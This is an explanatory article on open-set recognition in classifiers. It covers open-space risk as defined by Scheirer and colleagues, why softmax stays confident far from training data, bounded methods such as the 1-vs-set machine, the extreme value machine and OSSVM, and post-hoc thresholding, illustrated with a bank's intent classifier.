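# Open-space risk and adaptive decision boundaries in open-set recognition

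## What problem does open-set recognition pose?

Open-set recognition is classification in which some inputs belong to classes that were absent from training. The classifier has to label inputs from its training classes correctly and reject the rest. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first formally defined the task, for computer vision. In the paper's usage, classification starts from a fixed list of classes, whereas recognition has to pick out a few classes from a much larger, unlisted set of things. The problem also arises with text. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) gives the examples of a program that attributes documents to authors and may encounter an impostor, and a chatbot that may receive a request outside its range.

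Suppose a bank builds an assistant to handle three kinds of request: lost cards, failed top-ups and questions about exchange rates. Its engineers collect examples of each and train a classifier to sort new messages by intent, or the purpose behind a message. If a customer then asks about a mortgage, the message fits none of the three intents.

Working assistants can have lists nearly as short. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant of Ryt Bank in Malaysia, whose intent classifier sorts messages into a few broad intents, such as payments and general questions, and sends each message to the program for that intent. A wrong label starts the wrong procedure, although at Ryt Bank the customer still has to approve any transfer. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, consider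 a false acceptance worse than a needless rejection because the first produces a completely wrong answer, while the second at least prompts the customer to try again.

### Why an ordinary classifier always picks a known label

An ordinary classifier cannot decline the mortgage question. A network first turns the message into a feature vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a feature space, where similar messages should lie close together. In a toy space of two numbers, "I lost my card" might become (1, 4). Real vectors are longer. For rejection, *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) uses a small language model that produces 384 numbers per message.

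From the feature vector the classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. For the mortgage question the logits might be 0.1 for lost card, 1.0 for failed top-up and 2.0 for exchange rate. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here the probabilities are 0.10, 0.24 and 0.66, so the assistant replies with exchange rates. The formula makes the three probabilities sum to 1 even when none of the classes fits. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from each would give every class a very low score but leave the probabilities unchanged.

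Distance from the training examples need not lower the confidence either. Scheirer and colleagues point out that a support vector machine, a classifier that in its simplest form separates two classes with a flat plane, gives everything on one side of the plane the same label, however far away it lies. Softmax can even become more confident with distance. If the logits are a linear function of the feature vector with no constant term, doubling the vector doubles the logits, and the probability of "exchange rate" rises from 0.66 to 0.86. Multiplying the original vector by ten raises it above 0.9999. The region far from all training examples is called open space, and the danger of labelling it as known is called open-space risk.

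Training doesn't discourage this, because it minimises empirical risk, the average error on examples of the known classes, and the mortgage question isn't one of those examples. Once a classifier can reject requests, wrongly rejecting a known one also counts as an error, so 5 wrong labels and 25 rejections among 100 known requests give an empirical risk of 0.30.

The centroid of a class, which matters for methods that measure distance, is the mean of the class's feature vectors. Three lost-card messages at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3) have their centroid at (2, 4), and all lie within about 1.4 of it. A mortgage question at (6, 1) lies 5 from the centroid, so a rule that accepted only messages within 2 of it would reject the question, though real classes are seldom so well separated.

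### Known classes, unseen classes and known unknowns

A known class, such as "lost card", has labelled training examples. An unseen class, such as "mortgage", appears only after training, and the classifier should reject inputs that belong to it. Papers on intents call such a class "open", "unknown" or "out-of-scope". "Unseen" means that the class has no labelled examples for the task at hand, although a language model pre-trained on general text has probably processed many sentences about mortgages. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) face the same problem with CLIP, a model pre-trained on a vast range of images and text, so they define an unknown input as one that matches none of the class names the user supplies. In *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, van den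 Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) are stricter and train every network from scratch, so that pre-training cannot leak information about the unseen classes.

Known unknowns are real training examples that belong to none of the known classes. For example, the bank might collect questions about the weather and mark them "none of these". *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. It also creates artificial examples, called pseudo-open samples, by mixing feature vectors from two known classes.

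Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, add a category for classes with no training examples but with some other information, such as a written description. These classes belong mainly to zero-shot learning, which tries to name new classes instead of rejecting them.

Known unknowns help, but they do not solve the problem. Larson and colleagues trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, on 150 intents plus an extra class with 100 out-of-scope examples. It labelled 96.9% of the in-scope test queries correctly but caught only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. With 250 out-of-scope training examples, it caught 59.2%. Good examples are also laborious to collect. When crowd workers answered prompts meant to elicit out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

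### Related tasks

Several other tasks involve refusing or flagging an input. They differ in their training data and in the answer they require.

| Task | Training data | Answer for a new input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Labelled examples of known classes | A known class |
| Classification with a reject option | Labelled examples of known classes | A known class, or no answer if an error is likely |
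| Anomaly detection | Mostly normal examples, often treated as one class | Normal or abnormal |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Usually labelled examples of known classes | Inside or outside the training distribution, often with a known class as well |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of known classes, sometimes with known unknowns | A known class, or "unseen" |

The reject option is the easiest of these to confuse with open-set recognition. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection is refusing to choose between known classes, as with the message "my card is gone and so is my top-up", which falls between two of them. Novelty rejection is refusing an input that resembles nothing in the training set, such as the mortgage question. Labelled mortgage questions would turn "mortgage" into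 a known class, but more examples do not settle a case where the known classes truly overlap. Geng and colleagues use the term "classification with reject option" only when every test input comes from a known class and the classifier abstains because its confidence is low. Hendrickx and colleagues include both kinds of rejection, and in this broader usage open-set recognition is classification with novelty rejection.

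Anomaly detection ignores the class labels. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes its close relative, novelty detection, as open-set recognition with $K = 1$. If the bank's assistant pooled all its intents into one "normal" class, it could reject messages outside that class, but it would still need a second classifier to tell a lost card from a failed top-up. In Xu and colleagues' system, a gate first accepts or rejects each message, and ordinary classifiers then label the accepted ones.

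Open-set recognition is less clearly distinct from out-of-distribution detection. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) places both tasks in one framework with anomaly, novelty and outlier detection. A distribution can change because new classes appear (semantic shift) or because familiar classes look different (covariate shift). A lost-card message full of slang is an example of covariate shift. An out-of-distribution detector may flag it, but an open-set classifier should still label it "lost card".

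Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection differ more in their experiments than in their definitions. Open-set studies usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while out-of-distribution studies commonly take their unfamiliar inputs from a different dataset. Miyai and colleagues found no open-set papers using models such as CLIP at the leading conferences and journals by June 2024, and concluded that the distinction had effectively disappeared for such models. Later work, including that of van den Bergh and colleagues, still uses the term "open-set recognition".

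### The standard experiment

Nobody can collect examples of every class that might turn up, so researchers simulate unseen classes by hiding some of the classes they have. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020), in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, follow the usual procedure for text. They keep 25%, 50% or 75% of a dataset's classes as known and remove the others from the training set. At test time they restore the hidden classes and merge them into a single class, $K+1$, whose examples the model should reject. They report averages over ten runs.

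The share of classes kept is the known-class ratio:

$$\text{known-class ratio} = \frac{\text{number of known classes}}{\text{number of all classes in the dataset}}$$

One of their three datasets is BANKING77, a set of 13,083 customer queries in 77 intents that Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues released in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020). At a known-class ratio of 25%, 19 intents are known and 58 serve as the unseen classes. The same set-up works for a large language model. In an example from *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025), the model receives a prompt with 19 banking intents and a customer's question about an exchange fee, and must choose one of the labels or "unknown". This question is harder than one about mortgages because exchange rates are on the list.

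Older image papers often report openness instead of the ratio. In the version that Geng and colleagues recommend, it is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{test}}}}$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ count the classes in training and at test. Openness is 0 when nothing is hidden, and about 0.37 for BANKING77 with 19 known intents. The original formula also counted the classes that the system is meant to recognise, and it could give impossible values: with 3 such classes, 10 in training and 15 at test, openness comes out below zero.

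Hidden classes are an imperfect substitute for real unknown inputs. Larson and colleagues object that hidden classes form a small set of coherent topics, whereas real users ask about anything, so their dataset adds 1,200 out-of-scope queries collected from crowd workers, such as "how are my sports teams doing". One advantage of hiding classes is that the unseen inputs come from the same source as the known ones, so a method cannot succeed merely by detecting a different style of writing or photography. The choice of classes to hide also matters, and van den Bergh and colleagues use three image benchmarks that become harder as the known and unseen classes grow more alike.

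### Accuracy, F1, AUROC and the open-set classification rate

Suppose the bank tests a system with two known intents on 200 messages, half of them from unseen classes. Each row below shows how the system classified the messages of one true class.

| True class | Labelled "lost card" | Labelled "failed top-up" | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost card | 45 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Failed top-up | 5 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
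| Unseen | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy over $K+1$ classes counts a rejected unseen message as correct. The three correct cells hold 45, 25 and 80 messages, so accuracy is 150/200, or 0.75. This figure depends on the proportion of known and unseen messages in the test set. A system that rejected every message would score 0.50 here and about 0.75 on BANKING77 with 25% of the classes known.

F1 looks at one class at a time. Precision is the share of the messages given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of a class's messages that receive the right label. For "lost card" they are 45/60 = 0.75 and 45/50 = 0.90. F1 is their harmonic mean,

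$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives 0.82 for "lost card", 0.59 for "failed top-up" and 0.78 for the unseen class. Macro F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.73. Every class has equal weight in it, so the weak result on top-ups pulls it down although only a quarter of the messages concern top-ups. Zhang and colleagues report this average, and also F1 for the known classes (0.70 here) and for the unseen class separately. The order of the arithmetic matters slightly: averaging precision and recall over the classes first and combining them afterwards would give 0.74.

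All these numbers describe a system whose rejection rule is already fixed. Many systems give each input a score, higher for inputs that look known, and accept those above a threshold $\theta$. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate known from unseen inputs across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, with ties counting half. If two known messages score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unseen ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the known message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

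AUROC ignores the class labels, as Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, object: a lost-card message accepted as a failed top-up counts as a success. They prefer the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, adapted from face recognition. It plots two quantities against each other as the threshold moves:

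$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the correct label and a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unseen inputs with a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all unseen inputs}}$$

In the bank's test, the correct classification rate (CCR) is 70/100 = 0.70 and the false positive rate (FPR) is 20/100 = 0.20, which gives one point on the curve. At the same threshold, the AUROC calculation would count 75 known messages as correctly accepted, including the 5 top-up messages labelled "lost card".

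When the threshold is low enough that the system accepts every input, FPR is 1 and CCR equals the accuracy on known classes without rejection. CCR cannot exceed that accuracy, so neither can the area under the OSCR curve, a common single-number summary. A method can therefore increase the area by classifying known classes more accurately, by separating them better from unseen ones, or both.

Applications that tolerate few false acceptances depend on the far left of the curve, where the false positive rate is lowest. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) recommends a logarithmic false positive rate axis to make that part visible, and reports that some methods have no points there. Too many of their scores round to 1 at the computer's precision, and no threshold can separate inputs with the same score.

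## What is open-space risk, and how can it be bounded?

Scheirer and colleagues quantified open-space risk as the share of a classifier's accepted region that lies in open space. A learning algorithm can be designed to keep this share low while also limiting errors on the known classes.

### The ratio and the objective

The definition covers one known class at a time. Let $f(x) = 1$ if the classifier accepts the feature vector $x$ as, say, a lost-card message, and $f(x) = 0$ if it does not. Open-space risk is then

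$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

where $O$ is the open space and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and all the training examples of the class. Because $f$ is always 0 or 1, each integral is simply a volume, or an area if there are only two features. The numerator is the volume that the classifier accepts in open space, and the denominator is all the volume that it accepts.

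Suppose the lost-card messages have their centroid at (2, 4) and open space begins at a distance of 2 from it. A rule that accepts everything within 3 of the centroid covers an area of $9\pi$, of which $5\pi$ is open space, so its risk is 5/9, or about 0.56. A rule that accepts only messages within 2 has a risk of 0.

The outer ball $S_o$ is needed because some classifiers accept an infinite region, and a ratio of two infinite volumes is undefined. Scheirer and colleagues also need it to justify using volume as the measure. They rely on the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. The space has to be finite because a constant probability cannot extend over infinite space and still sum to 1. The radius of the ball is arbitrary, but it does not affect the risk if the accepted region fits inside. For example, the rule with radius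 3 has a risk of 0.56 whether the outer ball has a radius of 10 or 1,000. If the accepted region is infinite, the risk changes with the size of the ball.

The general definition does not specify what distance counts as "far". Defining open space as everything outside the true region of the class would require knowing that region, and finding it is the recognition problem itself.

Open-space risk is useless as a target on its own, because a rule that accepted only a speck around one training message would have a risk of zero. Scheirer and colleagues therefore add a weighted empirical risk and look for the function that minimises the sum:

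$$\underset{f \in \mathcal{H}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \left\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r \, R_E\big(f(\hat V \cup \hat K)\big) \right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of functions the classifier can represent, $\hat V$ holds the training examples of the class in question, and $\hat K$ holds those of the other known classes. $R_E$ is the empirical risk on both sets. The weight $\lambda_r$ multiplies the empirical risk, so raising it favours classifying the known examples correctly over limiting open-space risk.

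Suppose the rule with radius 2 makes errors on 20% of the training messages and the rule with radius 3 on only 2%. With $\lambda_r = 1$ the totals are 0.20 and 0.58, so the tighter rule is better. Raising $\lambda_r$ to 5 changes the totals to 1.00 and 0.66, which makes the wider rule better. The two totals are equal when $\lambda_r$ is about 3.1. The theory doesn't determine the right weight. Scheirer and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, and they also allow hard limits on either type of training error for applications that need them.

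### Why a half-space has unbounded open space

A linear classifier accepts every $x$ for which $w \cdot x + b > 0$. In two dimensions this is everything on one side of a line, and in general it is a half-space. To calculate the risk, Scheirer and colleagues draw a ball of radius $r_y$ around the training data and a much larger ball of radius $r_o$ with the same centre, and treat the shell between them as open space. If the plane passes through the centre, the classifier accepts half of each ball. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the radius to the power $d$, so

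$$R_O = 1 - \left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d$$

If there are two features, $r_y = 5$ and $r_o = 100$, the risk is 0.9975, and it approaches 1 as the outer ball grows. More training examples from other known classes may shift or tilt the plane, but they cannot bound the region on its far side.

### Two parallel planes

The earliest remedy was the 1-vs-set machine, which Scheirer and colleagues introduced together with the definition of open-space risk. It adds a second plane to an ordinary linear support vector machine, parallel to the first and on the far side of the class. The classifier accepts only points in the region between the two planes, called a slab.

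Training begins with a slab that just contains the class's own examples. The algorithm then moves each plane step by step, from the score of one training example to the next, as long as the total risk falls. For this purpose a simpler expression replaces the ratio of volumes. If $t$ is the thickness of the slab divided by the thickness needed to hold all the class's examples, the main part of it is

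$$t + \frac{1}{t}$$

The term $t$ penalises a slab that is too thick, and $1/t$ penalises one that is too thin. Their sum is lowest at $t = 1$, where it equals 2, and rises to 2.5 if the slab is twice or half as thick as the data. Two further terms, whose weights the user chooses, account for the space next to each plane.

Scheirer and colleagues argue that a slab of fixed thickness has an open-space risk of zero, because its share of a ball shrinks to nothing as the ball grows. But this share is measured against the whole ball, while the definition divides by the accepted region only. Take a strip between the heights 1 and 3 above the centre of the same two circles, with radii 5 and 100. The strip covers only 1.3% of the large circle, but 95% of that covered area lies outside the small circle, and this share approaches 100% as the large circle grows. By the original ratio, the slab ends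 up no better than the half-space. Fei and Liu (2016) also point out in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification* that the slab still extends without limit between its planes.

The 1-vs-set machine did help in practice. In one experiment, classifiers learned an object class from 70 photographs of it and 14 from each of five other classes, then had to reject photographs from 87 classes, most of them new. The 1-vs-set machine had a higher F1 than the ordinary linear machine on each of the 25 classes it handled best. Choosing those classes biases the comparison in its favour, but in tests over all the classes it also outperformed linear machines in all but one comparison. Cutting away most of a half-space evidently removes many false acceptances, even if the remainder is infinite.

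### Probabilities that fall with distance

A limit in every direction requires a score that falls as an input moves away from the data, whichever way it moves. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, call this a compact abating probability. "Abating" refers to the fall, and "compact" to the finite region that remains once the score is cut off. Jang and Kim (2020), in *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition*, restate the condition. For every point $x$ there must be a training example $x^*$ of the class such that

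$$0 < A(x) \le \Psi\big(d(x, x^*)\big)$$

where $A$ is the score, $d$ is distance, and $\Psi$ is a continuous function that decreases towards zero fast enough for its square to have a finite integral. The bound follows in one step. If the classifier accepts only scores of at least $\delta$, then $\Psi(d)$ must also be at least $\delta$, and this holds only up to some finite distance. The accepted region therefore lies inside a finite number of balls around training examples.

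The extreme value machine of Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, is a concrete case. Each stored training example $x_i$ gives a new input $x'$ the score

$$\Psi_i(x') = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x' \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right)$$

and the class score is the highest of these. The scale $\lambda_i$ and shape $\kappa_i$ come from a Weibull distribution, a standard model for the smallest values in a sample. The algorithm fits it to half the distances from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbours in other classes. Solving for distance shows that each example accepts a ball of radius $\lambda_i(-\ln\delta)^{1/\kappa_i}$. With $\lambda_i = 2$ and $\kappa_i = 2$, the radius is 1.7 at a threshold of 0.5 and 3.0 at a threshold of 0.1.

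These balls are bounded, but their size depends on where the other known classes are. An isolated class gets large balls, even though the space around it may be empty only because nobody collected examples of what belongs there.

A distance-based score does not automatically satisfy the condition. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, consider classifiers that measure an input's distance to the centroid of each class and convert the distances to probabilities with softmax. When an input is far from all the centroids, the class with the nearest one gets a probability close to 1. For example, with centroids at 0 and 2 on a line and minus half the squared distance as the logit, an input exactly on the centroid at 0 belongs to that class with probability 0.88. An input at −10, far from both centroids, belongs to the same class with probability above 0.999999. Both distances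 are larger for the second input, but softmax uses only the difference between the logits.

Bendale and Boult prove that, without that normalisation, a weighted sum of compact abating scores with no negative weights can meet any limit on open-space risk, even zero, if the threshold is high enough. They acknowledge that a classifier may have little or no ability to generalise at the zero-risk threshold, meaning that it would reject most new examples of its own classes. OpenMax applies a related idea to the features of a deep network, and Bendale (2016) proved that its open-space risk is also bounded.

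### Closed balls

Fei and Liu extended open-space risk to text and defined the accepted region of each class as a single ball around its centre. Their program computes a centre for the class, then describes every document by ten similarities to it: five similarity measures, each applied to single words and to word pairs. The radius comes indirectly from a support vector machine, which learns to separate the class from the others using these ten numbers. A minimum similarity to the centre corresponds roughly to a maximum distance from it, so a linear boundary in the similarity space becomes a ball in the document space.

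The shape of the region depends on the similarity measure. Cosine similarity, for example, does not depend on vector length, so a threshold on it alone accepts an unbounded cone unless all vectors have the same length. A ball suits a class only if the class spreads equally in all directions. Fei and Liu explicitly assume that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same variance along every axis.

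Their version of the definition takes open space to be everything outside the ball and lets the classifier accept everything inside it. The accepted region then contains no open space, so the risk is zero for any radius and cannot help to choose one. The choice of radius therefore depends entirely on the training examples of the known classes.

### When an RBF support vector machine is bounded

Support vector machines need not have flat boundaries. A common variant uses a radial basis function (RBF), a similarity that falls with distance:

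$$K(x_i, x) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x \rVert^2}$$

The machine accepts $x$ if

$$\sum_{i} y_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x) + b > 0$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for training examples of the class and −1 for the others, $\alpha_i \ge 0$ is the weight that training gives to example $i$, and $b$ is a constant called the bias.

Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, show that whether the accepted region is finite depends on the bias $b$. Far from every training example, the similarities all fade to zero and only $b$ remains. The machine therefore rejects everything beyond some distance if $b$ is negative, and accepts everything beyond some distance if $b$ is positive. If $b$ is exactly zero, the outcome depends on the training data.

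To force the bias below zero, they add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + \lambda b$$

The first two terms are those of an ordinary support vector machine. They favour a wide margin between the classes and penalise violations $\xi_i$ of it at a rate $C$. The new term penalises a high bias. It changes one constraint in the equations for the weights, so that $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ must equal $\lambda$ instead of zero, which shifts weight towards the class's own examples. At the largest possible $\lambda$, the examples of other classes have no weight, leaving nothing to optimise in training. The parameter search therefore stays below that value, and it also discards any setting that leaves the bias at zero or above. The journal version, *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2022), gave the method its name, open-set support vector machine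 (OSSVM).

Ordinary support vector machines are often bounded even without the extra term. When Mendes Júnior and colleagues trained one machine per class against all other known classes, most had the negative bias that bounds the class's region. When they trained on pairs of classes, only about half did. They suggest informally that many classes together tend to surround the one in question and so close its boundary. A ring-shaped class that encloses the others has no class outside it, so its region stays open.

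A negative bias guarantees that the accepted region is finite, but the region can still be large. Near an isolated example with a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.2, the machine accepts inputs up to a distance of 1.3 if $\gamma = 1$, and up to 13 if $\gamma = 0.01$.

The experiments suggest that guaranteeing bounded open-space risk matters less than one might hope. On datasets of images, handwriting, sign language and network intrusions, with 3 to 12 known classes, OSSVM ranked first on most measures. The extreme value machine, which also bounds the risk, and PI-SVM, which does not always do so, were close behind. PI-SVM fits a Weibull distribution to the lowest scores of each class's own examples, and it can accept an infinite region if the bias falls within the range of those scores.

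### Why volume is a poor stand-in for unseen inputs

What a user of the system cares about is how many unseen inputs it accepts. If $q(x)$ is the density of unseen inputs at $x$, the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \int f(x)\,q(x)\,dx$$

Nobody knows $q$, so open-space risk in effect treats it as constant, but real requests are not spread evenly through the feature space. Questions about mortgages probably lie near other banking questions, and an accepted region at the edge of the outer ball may never receive a request. A tight boundary with a risk of zero can still accept 30 of 100 mortgage questions. A half-space with a risk near 1 can reject all 100 if they fall outside it.

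Whether a spread is even also depends on how one measures the features. Suppose a classifier receives messages of 1 to 100 words and accepts those of up to 10. It accepts about 9% of the range if the feature is the number of words, and half of the range if the feature is the logarithm of that number. Neither scale is more natural, and a neural network learns its own. Scheirer and colleagues present their ratio as only one possible definition. They note that other definitions could include class probabilities, but would require more assumptions about classes of which nothing is known.

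In the feature spaces of modern language models, the ratio has a more practical defect. The base version of BERT produces 768 numbers per message. Increasing the radius of a ball by 10% multiplies its volume by

$$1.1^{768} \approx 6 \times 10^{31}$$

Suppose again that open space begins at the edge of the training data. A boundary exactly at that edge has a risk of 0. If the boundary lies 0.1% further out, the risk is 0.54, and at 1% it is 0.9995. Beyond that, the risk hardly changes, whether the boundary is 10% too wide or ten times too wide.

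This volume-based risk is hard to minimise by gradient descent, which needs a loss that changes gradually as the boundary moves. The risk rises steeply in a very narrow zone and is almost flat beyond it. The trade-off in the objective also breaks down. In the earlier example with two features, moving the radius from 2 to 3 added 0.56 to the total. With 768 features, the same move adds almost exactly 1, and so does a move from 2 to 200, so the objective barely penalises any expansion beyond 3. A practical method must therefore penalise something other than volume, such as the radius, though this may not strike the intended balance.

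### Feature space and input space

All of these bounds apply to the space in which the method measures distance. For a deep network, this is the feature space, and the network $\varphi$ maps each customer message $m$ to a point $\varphi(m)$ in it. The system accepts every message for which $\varphi(m)$ falls inside the boundary, and the set of such messages can be very large even if the boundary is tight.

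In the simplest example, the slab, the "network" drops one of two coordinates and keeps the height. The region between heights 1 and 3 is a bounded interval on the remaining axis but an infinite strip in the original plane. Every point in the strip differs from some accepted training point only in the dropped coordinate.

Bendale and Boult prove that, for such linear maps, limiting the risk after the map also limits it before. The proof relies on the outer ball to bound the space along the discarded directions. They caution that a small risk in the reduced space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions when measured in the original space. The theorem does not cover deep networks because they are not linear.

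Feng and Pasquali (2024), in *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest*, found a similar problem with random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees. The proximity of two inputs in a forest is roughly how often they end up in the same leaf of a tree. But all points in an unbounded region of the input space can have identical proximities to the training data, so a cut-off on proximity accepts all of them or none. Feng and Pasquali instead use the proximities to learn a distance in the original features, and use that distance to decide which inputs to reject.

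Training a classifier only on known classes does not teach it to separate unseen classes from them. It may need only a few features of a sentence to tell lost cards from failed top-ups, and a mortgage question can share those features. In the extreme case, a network maps every message to the same point, such as (2, 4). A boundary of radius 2 around that point has zero open-space risk, but the system accepts every message.

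Boundedness can also be trivial. If a network's last layer limits every feature to values between −1 and 1, the whole feature space is a finite cube, so even a linear classifier accepts only a bounded region.

The source of the features also affects how to interpret the experiments. For the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mendes Júnior and colleagues took features from networks trained on all ten classes, including those later treated as unseen, so the networks had already learned to separate the supposedly unseen classes. For ImageNet, they avoided this problem by testing on 360 classes that the network had not been trained to recognise.

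### How later papers redefine the term

Later work kept the name and changed what it measures. In the table, "accepted" means accepted as the class in question unless stated otherwise.

| Source | Open space | Denominator of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Scheirer and colleagues | Space far from the known data | Accepted volume inside the outer ball |
| Bendale and Boult | Points farther than $r$ from every known training example | Accepted volume inside the outer ball |
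| Fei and Liu | Everything outside a ball around the class centre | Accepted volume inside the outer ball |
| Jang and Kim | Accepted points that score more than $r$ below every training example of the class | All accepted volume, with no outer ball |
| Feng and Pasquali | Everything outside the support of the training data | Volume accepted as any known class |

Bendale and Boult define "far" as outside every ball of radius $r$ centred on a training example. These balls follow the shape of a class better than one large ball does, but the extent of open space now depends on $r$. With the lost-card messages at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3), and $r = 0.5$, the centroid at (2, 4) is in open space because the nearest message is 1 away. A new lost-card message at the centre of its class would then count as a risk. The problem is worse with hundreds of features, where even the nearest training example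 is seldom close.

Feng and Pasquali's version covers all known classes at once, which suits a classifier with several labels but can hide a failure in one class. For example, if one class accepts a volume of 90 with no open space and another accepts a volume of 10 that is all open space, the combined risk is only 0.10. Defining the "support" of the data also requires a further choice, like Bendale and Boult's $r$, because a finite set of points has no volume.

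Jang and Kim depart furthest from the original definition of open space. They place a small network for each class on top of shared image features, and each network has a sigmoid output that scores the input between 0 and 1. They define open space by these scores instead of distance. A point is in a class's open space if its score is high enough to be accepted but clearly lower than the score of every training example of that class. They prove that a suitable threshold reduces the open-space risk to zero.

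That guarantee is much weaker than it would be under the original 2013 definition. Suppose the score is the sigmoid of a single feature, and the training examples lie at 2, 3 and 4. A threshold equal to the score at 2 accepts every value from 2 upwards, including one million. Since one million scores higher than any training example, it is not in open space under the new definition, and the risk is zero. Under the original definition, the accepted region is the half-space again, with a risk close to 1. Jang and Kim's proof requires the score to fall in only one direction, whereas a compact abating probability must fall in every direction.

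In Jang and Kim's tests on handwritten characters, their method outperformed OpenMax and other methods as the share of unseen classes grew. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, softmax-based methods did slightly better when few classes were unseen, and Jang and Kim's method did better when more were. These results are evidence that separate sigmoid scores help with rejection, but they don't support the theorem, which would also hold for a linear classifier that accepts half of the feature space.

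## How does post-hoc thresholding reject unseen classes?

The cheapest way to add rejection to the bank's assistant is to leave the trained classifier alone and check each of its answers. This is post-hoc thresholding, and it involves two choices, a score $\gamma(x)$ and a cut-off $\theta$. In the notation of van den Bergh and colleagues, the decision is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} k^*(x) & \text{if } \gamma(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

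where $k^*(x)$ is normally the class with the highest logit. Distances run the other way, so a distance score accepts values below the cut-off.

AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold, so a method with a high AUROC can still perform badly in use. If the network maps two inputs to the same point in feature space, no score computed from the features can separate them.

### Scores from the logits

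The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the predicted class. For the mortgage question with logits 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0, it is 0.66. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this score on images, text and speech. When they gave a handwritten-digit classifier random noise, the top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, and the AUROC was 0.90. The probability therefore ranked inputs fairly well even though it was a poor measure of confidence, and a useful cut-off for that classifier would have to be well above 0.9.

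The maximum logit method uses the highest logit itself, without applying softmax. It therefore keeps information about the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. But logits have no fixed scale, so a cut-off that suits one network may be useless for another.

The energy score is closely related to the maximum logit. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) compares it with three other scores. It is based on the logarithm of $\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is 2.4 in the same example. When one logit is much larger than the rest, this logarithm is almost equal to the maximum logit.

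### Why a softmax threshold does not bound open space

Suppose a network describes each message by a single feature $x$. Lost-card messages lie between 1 and 3, with their mean at 2, and top-up messages lie between −3 and −1, with their mean at −2. The logits are $x$ for lost card and $-x$ for failed top-up, so the probability of "lost card" is

$$p = \frac{e^{x}}{e^{x} + e^{-x}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

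| $x$ | Position | Top softmax probability | Maximum logit | Distance to nearer mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Midway between the classes | 0.50 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | Inner edge of "lost card" | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Mean of "lost card" | 0.98 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Outer edge of "lost card" | 0.998 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | Far from all data | Above 0.99999999 | 10 | 8 |

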